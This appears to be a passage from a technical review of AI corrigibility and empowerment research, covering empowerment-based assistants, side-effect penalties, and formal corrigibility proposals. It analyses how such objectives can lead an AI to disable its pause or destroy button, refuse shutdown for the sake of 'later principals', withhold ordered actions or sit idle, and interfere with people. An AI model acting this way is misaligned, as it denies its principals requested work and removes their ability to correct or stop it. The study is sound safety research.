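They also tested the new method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human player had learned by imitating recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91.3, a random assistant 69.3 and AvE 5.1. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where all the scores were low, the new method scored 8.4 and the random assistant 6.0. The AI in the ring-shaped kitchen waited until the human had put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner, but following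 the human increased the effect of the human's action.

Neither task involved a lasting loss of options. A cook uses up an onion by putting it in a pot, but then he goes on to the next dish. Myers and colleagues acknowledged this gap and wrote that perhaps the main risk of their method was that it might work against goals that limit what else a person can do. For example, they wrote, having a child limits where a family can go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant to get in the way of having children. They proposed no fix and had not yet tested the method with real people.

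*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier work of this kind mostly paired one assistant with one simulated user, or treated bystanders as adversaries. Those tests could not show what happens when helping one person takes options away from another.

Goal-attainment power, Heitzig and Potham's count of the goals a person can reliably attain, has been tested once, in a small experiment they ran in 2025. They put an AI and a simulated human on a grid with a locked door. The human wanted to reach a square behind the door but could not open the door. The AI was not given this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. It first learned how the human would act for each goal if he expected the AI to do the worst thing it had not ruled out. Then it learned its own behavior by trial and error, with the human's goal-attainment power as its only reward.

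In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside so that the human could get through. Moving aside mattered because an AI standing in the doorway would have blocked the human's way. The result shows that the method can work, but five runs on one small map are weak evidence for any broader claim.

Unlocking the door also added squares within reach and removed none. The human never asked the AI to lock the door permanently or throw away the key. For harder cases, such as a button that destroys the AI, Heitzig and Potham derived what their formulas imply but did not train a system.

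### Suggesting code and leaving the choice to the user

The most realistic test so far involves a coding assistant built on a large language model, which suggests the next piece of a program as the programmer types. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix a common problem with such assistants. A suggestion starts well but goes on to make a decision that the programmer should have made. The programmer accepts the suggestion and then has to repair the part that is wrong.

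Their method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write what is predictable and then stop. It works as follows.

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the code before the cut and calculate how likely it finds the code that really came next, one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Multiply the probabilities together as the passage gets longer. Keep the longest passage whose combined probability is still above a threshold of $2^{-\eta}$, where the designer chooses $\eta$.
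4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that passage when it sees the code before the cut.

Suppose the next six tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The running products are 0.9, 0.86, 0.77, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.03. Ellis and colleagues used $\eta = 0.32$ in simulations, which sets the threshold at about 0.8 and ends the passage after two tokens. For real users they used $\eta = 4$, which lowers the threshold to 1/16 and ends the passage after five. The assistant learned where to stop from many such examples, so it does not repeat this calculation when someone uses it.

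The model that estimates the probabilities is given only the code, not the problem the program is meant to solve. If it were also given the problem, it could predict much of the solution, and the assistant would learn to write that part too.

The link with empowerment is indirect. When anyone could guess the next token, the person who types it has little influence on how the program turns out. Mathematically, the unpredictability of the next token is an upper limit on its effective empowerment. Ellis and colleagues estimate that limit from a single example, which they call a rough approximation. A token can also be unpredictable but unimportant, like a variable name.

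The stopping rule doesn't reliably stop the assistant at decisions either. At $\eta = 4$, the assistant can learn to write past a choice between two equally likely tokens, since this uses only one of its four bits. Conversely, about ninety consecutive tokens, each 97% likely, will use up all four bits, although none of them involves much of a choice.

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on a language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems, and first tested them with another language model simulating the programmer. With one of the assistants, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many of 554 competition problems as with the best alternative.

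Eighteen people then took part in an experiment. Each worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained to maximize human empowerment. The other was the same language model without that training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant came first.

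Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported $p$-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven participants (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

People accepted 8.08% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the alternative's, a relative increase of 31%. With both assistants, they turned down more than nine suggestions in ten. The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. Multiplying these counts by the acceptance rates gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the alternative. So participants didn't accept more help overall with Empower, but they had to deal with fewer suggestions they didn't want, which may well be why they liked it better.

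Participants also deleted less of the text they had accepted, 9.6 characters per suggestion with Empower against 12.9 with the alternative. But the average Empower suggestion was only about half as long. As a share of average suggestion length, they deleted 22% with Empower and 16% with the alternative, although accepted suggestions may have differed in length from the average. The abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, gives the 78% and 31% figures but no longer mentions the smaller number of suggestions.

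None of the participants had to give up an option for good, because they could delete anything they had accepted. The simulated programmer could only add text, so each of its steps was final within a run, but the assistant could not prevent a step because it could only offer text. This restriction on the assistant protects the user from anything like the hovering copilot. An assistant that could also edit files, send messages or hold back a command would have more ways to interfere.

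Empower has the assistant do the predictable part of the work and leaves the rest to the person. Unlike the other methods, it doesn't add up a person's open options over time, so it gives the assistant no reason to keep him undecided. But a predictable step can also be irreversible. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could recognize when a person would predictably take some action and take it for him. Someone who has filled in every field of a bank transfer will very probably press "send". An assistant trained to do the predictable part would press it for him, and he would lose that chance to notice a wrong account number.

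## Penalties for lost options, blocked acts and idle systems

The assistants in these experiments earned reward for a person's control over events. By contrast, researchers designed penalties for lost options to prevent side effects, which are changes the AI's task doesn't call for, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path. Nobody can list every object like this in advance, so the penalty has to work without a list.

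Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the AI's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the AI's action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures how much has changed for the worse, and $\beta$ is the weight on that measure. The designer wants $\beta$ high enough that the robot will take a few extra seconds to walk around the vase, but low enough that it will still break the eggs it needs to make an omelette.

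### Measuring the loss

A simple choice for $d$ is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But then every irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, whether the AI breaks one vase or a hundred. In one test, the AI had to push a box out of its way, and no matter which way it pushed, it could not restore the original layout. The simple penalty therefore did not discourage the AI from taking the short route, which jammed the box in a corner.

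*Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at all states. If the AI can get from state $x$ to state $y$ in $n$ steps at best, the reachability of $y$ from $x$, written $R(x \to y)$, is $\gamma_r^n$, where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If chance plays a part, it is the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^n$ that any plan offers. Reachability is 1 for the present state and 0 for a state the AI can never reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

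$$d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{y} \max\{0,\ R(b \to y) - R(c \to y)\}$$

Here $K$ is the number of states, $b$ is the baseline state and $c$ is the state the AI's action leads to. With this penalty, the AI pushed the box to a place where it could still move the box.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the AI's reward as

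$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how much reward the AI could get on auxiliary goal $i$ by taking action $a$ now and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight. In experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, usually thirty of them, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

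In the example of the writer with four publishers, suppose his AI can file any of the four contracts in one step and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9. There are five possible states, and the AI files the third contract.

| State | Reachability if the AI does nothing | Reachability after filing | Loss | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third contract | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Each of the other three contracts | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

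The losses add up to 3.7, so relative reachability gives a penalty of $3.7/5 = 0.74$, multiplied by $\beta$. If the five states also serve as the auxiliary goals, the absolute changes add up to 3.8. The auxiliary values after doing nothing add up to 4.6, so under attainable utility preservation the penalty is $3.8/4.6 = 0.83$, multiplied by $\lambda$. If the AI earns one point for filing, it will file under relative reachability as long as $\beta$ is below about 1.35, and under attainable utility preservation as long as $\lambda$ is below about 1.21.

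### Who eats the sushi

These figures use a baseline in which the AI does nothing. The choice of baseline determines whether the AI is also penalized for what other people do. A *starting-state* baseline is the world as the AI found it, and an *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be by now if the AI had never acted. Turner and colleagues added a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the world as it would be at each step if the AI had skipped only its latest action.

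Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in a small grid that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish of sushi forward one square after each of the AI's actions, and a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt, so only the penalty could give it a reason to do so.

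Penalizing lost options against a starting-state baseline can give the AI a reason to stop a human from eating a dish. The dish was there at the start, and once the human has eaten it, no state with the dish in it can be reached. The AI can avoid the penalty for that loss by taking the dish away. Under the inaction baseline, the AI is not penalized for the meal, because the human would eat the dish whether or not the AI was present.

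Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with a pallet moving toward a human, and they counted stopping the pallet as interference. In 2020, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reused the restaurant test in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their AI earned a bonus for each possible later task it could still do, without knowing which task would come. They tried the bonus alone and then with a baseline, which limited the bonus to tasks that would have remained possible by default.

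| Test | Penalty or bonus | Baseline | Did the AI interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 2018 | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Starting state | Yes |
| Sushi, 2018 | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Inaction or stepwise inaction | No |
| Sushi, 2018 | Difficulty of returning to the baseline state | Any of the three | No |
| Pallet, 2019 | Attainable utility | Starting state | Yes |
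| Pallet, 2019 | Attainable utility | Inaction or stepwise inaction | No |
| Pallet, 2019 | Relative reachability | Inaction | No |
| Sushi, 2020 | Future tasks | None | Yes, once per episode |
| Sushi, 2020 | Future tasks | Inaction | No |

When a neural network estimated the bonus in the 2020 test, the AI interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

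The simple penalty passed the 2018 test only because the belt moved whatever the AI did, so the starting state was always out of reach and the penalty was always at its maximum. The Future of Life Institute's website describes an earlier version of the restaurant in which an AI with a penalty for irreversibility did take the dish. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the later work, notes that the environment has changed since.

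The 2020 paper also gives a formal definition of interference. Take away the task reward, so that the AI earns only the bonus. If some course of action then earns more than the default course, the AI has an incentive to interfere. In a world with two states, where the first turns irreversibly into the second unless the AI prevents it, the AI gains by preventing the change whenever

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

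where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that a later task will call for the first or the second state. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the AI would leave the human's meal alone only if tasks calling for an eaten dish were at least a hundred times as likely as tasks calling for an uneaten one. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their baseline removes this incentive in worlds without chance. They also point out that an AI maximizing empowerment would have the same incentive to interfere, and that they don't know how to define a measure based on empowerment that would avoid it.

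### When the order goes through the AI

An inaction baseline therefore leaves people free to do irreversible things themselves. If the writer signs the third contract and posts it, the AI receives no penalty, because he would have done so without it. If he tells the AI to file the same contract, the AI receives the full penalty of 0.74, because the comparison is with a world in which the AI did nothing and he still hasn't signed. The penalty depends on who carries out the act, even though the writer makes the same decision and gives up the same options in both cases.

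The penalty also depends on what the principal would do without help. If he would have gone to the post office himself, a baseline that extends far enough into the future includes his signature, and most of the penalty disappears. If he is ill, or only the AI has access to the filing system, the penalty remains, so the AI has more reason to refuse people the more they depend on it.

A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, so the robot can still make its omelette. One of the 2020 tests provides some support for this. The AI had to collect coins that disappeared when it picked them up, so it could not finish without irreversible acts. With the future-task bonus, it collected the coins and went around two boxes that it could have jammed against a wall to save time. But Krakovna and colleagues had tuned the bonus's weight for each environment, choosing the highest value that still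 let the AI complete its task, and a general assistant will receive orders for which nobody has tuned the weight.

A designer could try to use one weight for all orders. Under the stepwise baseline, the relative reachability penalty for a single step is always less than $\beta$, so with $\beta$ at 1 and a reward of one point for each order, the AI would carry out any order that takes one step. However, the penalty is also 0.74 if the AI files the second contract by mistake. Only the task reward distinguishes the obeyed order from the mistake, and the designer added the penalty because they feared the task reward might be wrong. Turner and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as loosely expressing how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. Raising the weight to protect against such errors also makes the AI less likely to carry out final acts that the principal wants.

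The ordinary inaction baseline adds a reason to delay, because the AI is penalized in every period in which the world differs from the one where it did nothing. Filing with ten periods left brings a total penalty of $10 \times 0.74\beta = 7.4\beta$, compared with $0.74\beta$ for filing in the last period. Unless the reward shrinks with time, the AI's best choice is to file in the last period.

This baseline can even lead the AI to undo what it was asked to do. In another belt test, the AI earned 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it could fall from the end and break. With most versions of the penalty, the AI collected the points and then put the vase back, because the penalty kept counting the intact vase as a departure from the baseline. The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalizing each action only once.

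But the stepwise baseline also has a fault. Suppose the AI has to open a door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The AI is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the AI gains nothing by closing the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues went back in 2020 to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode.

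Turner and colleagues use absolute values, so the AI is also penalized for opening options. An AI that unlocked a door for someone would be penalized for all the rooms it had made reachable. They accepted this because of a test in which the AI would be switched off unless it disabled the off switch. AIs penalized only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on removed no options. The full version with the stepwise baseline let the shutdown happen. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with an inaction baseline, but warned that penalizing gains can also hold the AI back from changes people want. Dropping the penalty for gains to make the AI more useful therefore makes it less ready to accept shutdown.

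### Doing nothing costs nothing

Since an AI that does nothing pays no penalty under the stepwise baseline, a high enough weight makes it idle. Turner and colleagues' gridworlds show exactly where this happens. Reaching the goal earned one point and ended the episode. Once the episode is over, the AI can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so every $Q_i$ falls to zero. The top of the fraction in the penalty then equals the bottom, and the total reward for finishing is

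$$1 - \lambda$$

The AI gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing. With $\lambda$ above 1, it never finished the task, whichever auxiliary goals it had drawn. The copilot that hovered instead of landing was in a similar position, since both would have lost their remaining options by completing their tasks.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. This is sensible in a test, where an idle AI does no harm and anyone can see that it hasn't reached the goal. They got good results with a default of 0.67, while very small values brought side effects back in the test with a crate. A working assistant would face many tasks, and the suitable range of $\lambda$ could differ for each. The principal may also find out too late that an idle assistant has let a deadline pass.

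*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting $\lambda$ while the AI is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical procedures that correct a threshold based on past errors. This guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Whether it would prevent idleness depends on which outcomes count as undesirable. If damage counts but failure to carry out orders does not, an idle AI satisfies the guarantee.

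People have also objected that training for corrigibility could itself make an AI idle. In an online discussion of Harms's proposal, which Potham and Harms's paper builds on, one participant argued that a highly capable AI trained only for corrigibility would "sit and do nothing". They argued that its developers would then also have to train it to act, and that the two kinds of training would conflict. Another participant replied that an AI of the kind Harms describes would carry out its principal's requests as part of being corrigible. The first participant then read some of the proposal and conceded that it was quite different from what they had imagined.

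The reply is right about Harms's definition. Harms wants to protect the principal's power to direct the AI, and an AI that ignores orders leaves the principal without that power. The objection is stronger against a narrower definition, in which corrigibility only means not resisting correction, because an AI that never acts never resists. It also leaves a practical difficulty for Harms, since developers would have to reward the AI for acting on requests, not just for causing no trouble.

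### A low-impact rule that outranks the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes attainable utility preservation part of a larger framework. The AI plays a game with a human who can switch it off. At each turn it can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for approval. It maximizes a weighted sum of five terms:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

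The first term, $U_1$, rewards the AI for waiting for approval. $U_2$ penalizes any change in whether the off switch works, and $U_3$ rewards true statements. $U_4$ penalizes the average change in a set of auxiliary functions, and $U_5$ rewards doing the task. The weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Nayebi proves that an AI maximizing the weighted sum of these terms will wait for approval, leave the switch alone and tell the truth, but has not trained a system to test this.

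The low-impact term outranks the task by a wide margin, because the proof requires

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

$B$ is the largest absolute value the task utility can take, so $2B$ is the difference between the best and worst possible results. The proof requires $|c_{\min}|$ to be the smallest nonzero impact the measure can register, which makes even that impact count for more than the whole task.

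Suppose the writer wants the third contract filed and will approve if the AI proposes it. With the five states as auxiliary functions, filing has an average impact of $3.8/5 = 0.76$. If $B$ is 1 and the smallest impact is 0.02, then $\alpha_4$ has to be more than 100 times $\alpha_5$. Filing would lower the AI's score by more than $76\alpha_5$ and could raise it by at most $2\alpha_5$, so the AI scores higher by proposing to do nothing and waiting for approval. It still gets the full reward for deference, because $U_1$ rewards asking for permission regardless of what the permission is for.

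In Nayebi's one-round game, the action is fixed in advance and the AI chooses only what to tell the human. In the proof, the AI chooses the truthful message with the least impact. When the action is irreversible and the human could still refuse it, that is the message most likely to make him refuse.

Nayebi does not draw these conclusions, and the stated purpose of the low-impact term is only to prevent irreversible actions that the human has not explicitly approved. But the formula contains no exception for approved actions, and under the theorems, any impact above zero is a failure. Nayebi also adopts Soares and colleagues' condition that a corrigible AI should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. The framework meets this condition only for tasks that leave the auxiliary functions unchanged. The proof that humans benefit doesn't rule out idleness either, because in the one-round game it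 guarantees that the expected task utility is not negative, which an AI can achieve by doing nothing.

Nayebi's January 2026 workshop version changes the baseline. The 2025 version compares each outcome with a world that stays unchanged, so a person finishing a meal would count as an impact. The workshop version uses stepwise inaction, which compares each outcome with what would have happened if the AI did nothing at that step. This removes the penalty for the meal, but the AI still incurs one for filing a contract on the writer's orders.

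Two features of the workshop version could allow the AI to propose filing the contract. The first is the choice of auxiliary functions, which in Nayebi's examples include whether the off switch remains within reach and whether the AI's values are unchanged. Filing a contract affects neither, so with only these two functions the AI would propose filing it. But $U_4$ would then no longer protect vases or contracts, although Nayebi describes it as preserving a broad set of objectives.

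The other is a tolerance $\tau$, below which impacts are free:

$$U_4^{(\tau)} = -\max\{0,\ \text{impact} - \tau\}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.8, the AI incurs no penalty for filing and would propose doing so. It also incurs no penalty for filing the wrong contract, so the only safeguard against that mistake would be the writer noticing it before he gave his approval.

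## Protecting the principal's future choices against the present one

Nayebi's AI would withhold a contract because filing it changes too much. An AI may also withhold it to protect the principal's future self, who will have to live with the contract and might have wanted something else. The AI then sides with that future self against the present one, who is giving the orders. Harms encountered this problem in 2024 while trying to define corrigibility mathematically.

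### Queen Alice's servants

Harms's series *CAST*, short for "corrigibility as singular target", treats obedience, caution and willingness to be shut down as effects of one underlying property, corrigibility. His formula for corrigibility starts from the principal's power. On his account, a person has power if her values, through her actions, shape what happens.

To measure this, Harms compares two cases. In one, the person acts on her own values $v$. In the other, she acts on some other values $v'$, drawn at random from a fixed distribution $Q$. Her *local power* in an environment $x$ is the difference in how well things turn out, judged by $v$ both times:

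$$\text{localPower}(x,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\; a \sim P(A|x,v) \\ d \sim P(D|x,v',a)}}[v(d)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v' \sim Q,\; a' \sim P(A|x,v') \\ d' \sim P(D|x,v',a')}}[v(d')]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are her actions in the two cases, and $d$ and $d'$ are the outcomes. In both cases, the rest of the world responds as if her values were $v'$, so only her actions can carry information about $v$.

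Harms's example is a queen called Alice, whose servants bring her broccoli, cake or pizza. She values these at −50, 10 and 80 on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. The servants are careless and bring what she ordered only 70% of the time, and each of the other two dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.645$ and each other dish with probability 0.1775. Her average meal is worth

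$$0.645 \times 80 + 0.1775 \times 10 - 0.1775 \times 50 = 44.5$$

If random values had determined her order, each dish would have been equally likely, and the average meal would have been worth 13.3 to her. Her local power is the difference, about 31. With servants who always bring what she orders, the average meal is worth 70 and her local power rises to a little over 56.

Harms then imagines servants who ignore Alice's orders, infer her favorite dish from her body language and always serve it. Alice gets pizza every time, but her local power is zero because her orders make no difference. It is also zero if an AI forces her to order pizza regardless of what she values. In this respect the measure is better than counting open options, since Alice gains power only if somebody carries out her orders.

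Harms averages local power over all the values in $Q$ to get the principal's overall power. He fixed $Q$ in advance, with simpler sets of values more probable, because if $Q$ reflected the values she is actually likely to have, an AI could often raise her measured power by making her values more random. Fixing $Q$ also means that evidence about what she will really want has no effect on her measured power.

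*Empowerment*, in Harms's sense, is how much an AI's policy $\pi$ raises her expected power compared with a *null policy* $\pi_0$, under which the AI does nothing. An AI could still brainwash her if that made her more powerful, so Harms multiplies empowerment by a measure of how similar her values are to what they would have been under the null policy:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V|\pi),\, P(V|\pi_0)\big)$$

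The similarity runs from 1 for identical distributions of values to 0 for distributions that do not overlap. Harms called this term too restrictive, because the AI's score would fall if it talked with Alice about the history of philosophy and she changed her mind about something.

### Ten days of Alice

Harms tested the formula on a single round in which the AI acts, the principal, Alice, acts, and the AI responds. Suppose the AI is almost certain that Alice wants it switched off. It stays on at first, because once off it could not respond to any order she gave. It helps her express what she wants, and shuts down when she tells it to.

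But in this single round, the AI does no useful work before the order. A real principal would first ask for something and only later tell the AI to stop, so Harms extended the formula to several time steps. He gave Alice separate values and actions at each step, and took the average:

$$\text{averageCorrigibility}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{empowerment}_t(\pi) \times \text{sim}_t(\pi)$$

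Each of the $T$ time steps has equal weight, so the Alice giving orders at any one step counts for only $1/T$ of the total. Harms saw that an AI maximizing this average might refuse to shut down, because shutting down would deprive every later Alice of a powerful and obedient helper.

The comparison can be lopsided. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten days and the AI's help adds 25.5 points to Alice's power each day, the difference between careless and perfect servants. Ignoring shutdown orders lowers her power by, say, 5 points a day, because some of the values in $Q$ would have her switch the AI off. On the first day, she orders it to shut down. If the AI obeys, it adds 25.5 points on that day only, an average of 2.55 over the ten days. If it ignores all such orders, the average is 20.5. The best-scoring policy is to obey a shutdown order only on the tenth day, when no later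 Alice can lose power as a result.

The result holds even if Alice insists that she will never want the AI back and has a long record of keeping to her decisions, because the AI evaluates the later Alices with values drawn from $Q$. Harms drew the same conclusion for a principal who wants to spend her money. The AI may withhold the money because a later principal might want it, and no evidence about her likely wishes would change this.

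The later Alices do not benefit much either. When tomorrow's Alice asks for the money the AI saved for her, she has become the present Alice, and the AI keeps it for the Alices of the remaining days.

### An order that never expires

The average gives past principals the same weight as future ones. Alice's possible values can concern the whole course of history, so an order she gives on the first day can apply to everything afterwards. Harms imagined a first order to turn everything within reach into paper clips. The AI would remain inclined to do this however often the principal later said she had changed her mind. He was not sure this was entirely a fault, because an order to make the world good would also remain in force if a later principal developed a brain tumor and tried to cancel it.

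*Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, an essay on a question that Harms had left open, describes a simpler AI with the same defect. The AI gives every order equal weight, however old, and follows whichever one the principal has given most often. If the principal has told it on 364 days to buy apples and then asks for oranges because apples have become expensive, he would have to repeat the new order 364 times before the AI followed it.

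Averaging over a long period also spoils the comparison with the null policy. If the AI did nothing, Alice would probably replace it, and its replacement might gradually change her values. The similarity term would then reward the real AI for changing her values in the same way. Harms considered any one of these faults a good reason to reject the average as a measure of corrigibility.

### Weighting the present

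His repair was to replace the equal weights with the AI's own estimate of what time it is:

$$\sum_{t} P(\text{now} = t) \times \text{empowerment}_t(\pi) \times \text{sim}_t(\pi)$$

The AI has to work out the time from clocks and memories. As it becomes more certain of the time, it gives nearly all the weight to the present principal. In the ten-day example, only the first day then counts, and obeying the shutdown order scores 25.5 against 20.5 for refusing. The AI no longer weighs past orders against new ones or saves money for people who do not exist yet.

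Taken to its limit, this rule would have the AI serve only the principal of this instant. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* points out that such an AI would obey nothing, because every order takes some time to reach it. Harms suggested spreading a little of the weight over neighboring moments, but in the example this works only if today keeps most of the weight. If today has a share $w$ and later days have the rest, obeying scores $25.5w$ and refusing scores 20.5, so the AI obeys only if $w$ is above about 0.8.

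A critic of the repair feared that an AI devoted to the principal's present self would rewrite itself to serve that self permanently. Harms thought the AI would do this only if the principal's order conveyed that he wanted it, but conceded that an order to make paper clips could convey this if hardly anyone would give that order except people who valued only paper clips.

The repair also removes protection against choices the principal will soon regret. Suppose the writer tells his AI late one night to delete every copy of a manuscript. Because all the weight is on the present, his loss the next morning does not count. Harms acknowledged that his formula has no term for warning a principal about something the principal has failed to foresee.

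Spreading the weight would restore some of this protection, and Harms hoped it might make the AI check with its principal before acting, though he called this wishful thinking. It seems unlikely to work well because the AI would still draw the writer's later values from $Q$, so it would calculate the same future loss whether he was drunk or had thought about the deletion for a year. A weight that prevented the drunken deletion would also prevent the considered one.

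Harms later withdrew the whole formalism because of a different flaw. The minus sign before the second expectation could reward an AI for making the world terrible by most people's standards whenever the principal's orders matched the principal's values. Harms still defends training an AI for corrigibility alone, because he thinks corrigibility is simpler than human values and that developers would have a better chance of recovering from a near miss.

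### A button that ends the help

The conflict between present and later principals can arise whenever an AI adds up a principal's power over time, not only under Harms's formula. Heitzig and Potham's objective does this with goal-attainment power, and their analysis of a pause button and a destroy button shows the consequences for shutdown.

In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person has $y$ bits of power while the AI is active and helping him, and only $x$ bits while it is paused or after it has been destroyed. The AI controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work. Each working button adds one bit because it gives the person another option. In each period, the AI expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ and destroy it with probability $q$, if the corresponding button works.

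The AI therefore weighs giving the person an extra bit against the risk that the person will lose its help. Destroying the AI ends that help permanently and makes both buttons useless. By Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, the AI usually disables only the destroy button, but it also disables the pause button if $p$, $q$ or the value of its help is too large. For an example with $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and an AI discount factor of 0.99, they report that the AI keeps only the pause button if $p$ is below about 1/11 and $q$ is not negligible. If $q$ is small enough, the AI leaves both buttons on, and if the person is almost certain to pause it, it will usually disable both.

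The threshold of 1/11 may be too high. The proof appears not to use the objective's own penalty, which in the simplest case is $2^{-I}$. Under that penalty, a working pause button halves the penalty in every period, but a pause multiplies it by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, because the person loses ten bits of help. Leaving the button on is better than disabling both only if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.99p) + 0.99p \times 1{,}024\big] < 1$$

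This requires $p$ to be below about one in a thousand. By the same calculation, the destroy button stays on only if $q$ is below about one in 400,000, even for a person who never uses the pause button.

If the AI's help were worth one bit instead of ten, it would always leave the pause button on, and the limit for the destroy button would be about one in 600. So the result for the destroy button holds under either penalty, but a very helpful AI might tolerate pauses less readily than the proposition implies.

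Because of the dependence on $p$ and $q$, the AI has more reason to disable a button when the person is more likely to press it. The destroy button therefore works only for people who will almost never press it, which makes it a weak safeguard.

The model also leaves out the usual reason for destroying an AI, which is that something has gone wrong with it. Elsewhere in the paper, Heitzig and Potham propose that designers could make the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting randomly or even minimizing human power, to reduce people's dependence on it and protect them if it fails. This assumption might also give the AI a reason to leave the destroy button working, since pressing the button would limit the damage, but they do not calculate whether this would be enough.

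They make a related prediction about self-harm, this time without a formal analysis. An AI that cares about a person's future power will compare what he gains from having something dangerous with the power he would lose if he used it to harm himself. The AI will provide it only if it believes he most probably won't use it that way. It will be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because the objective gives extra weight to people with little power.

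One can use the same penalty to estimate how cautious the AI would be. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power, a tool would give him 4, and harming himself with it would permanently leave him with 0. The total penalty over all future periods is 12.5 without the tool, 6.25 with the tool if he stays safe, and 100 if he harms himself immediately. The AI provides the tool if it estimates the chance of harm to be below one in fifteen.

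"Harm" here means only a later loss of power. If the probability and size of that loss were equal, the AI would treat a climber who asks for a rope for a dangerous ascent the same way as a patient in a crisis who asks for pills. The climber has accepted the risk for the sake of the climb, but the calculation leaves out his reasons.

### Is this protection?

Prudent people give weight to their later selves, and an AI could do the same for its principal. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that a person whose values will change should choose with both present and future values in mind. In a draft, Simon Goldstein applies this idea to an AI whose own values change. He argues that an AI that aims to satisfy both its present and future goals could let people change those goals. Applied to a principal, the idea would support an AI that protects him from an order he is about to regret.

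The pause button strengthens the case for protection, because it lets a worried principal stop the AI at once and lose little if the alarm is false. Heitzig and Potham list refusing destruction, and sometimes even refusing a pause, among the effects that might count against their design. But they find it unclear whether such a refusal is undesirable, since the AI refuses only when doing so increases people's measured power.

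That defense relies on the AI's own model of the world to estimate how much its help is worth. If the model is wrong, the AI may value its help most highly when people have good reason to destroy it. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to wishful thinking.

By some definitions, an AI that refuses in this way is not corrigible at all. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible only if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Hudson wants this property partly because human preferences change. Harms's time average also takes account of changing preferences, but it does so by denying the principal authority now. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* says that refusing a request because the future principal might want something else is incorrigible.

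*Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes a plan under which humans remain in control from one under which they "ultimately wind up in control". It explains that an AI could satisfy the second by taking away people's power now and returning it much later. An AI that refuses to shut down for the sake of later principals reasons in the same way on a smaller scale.

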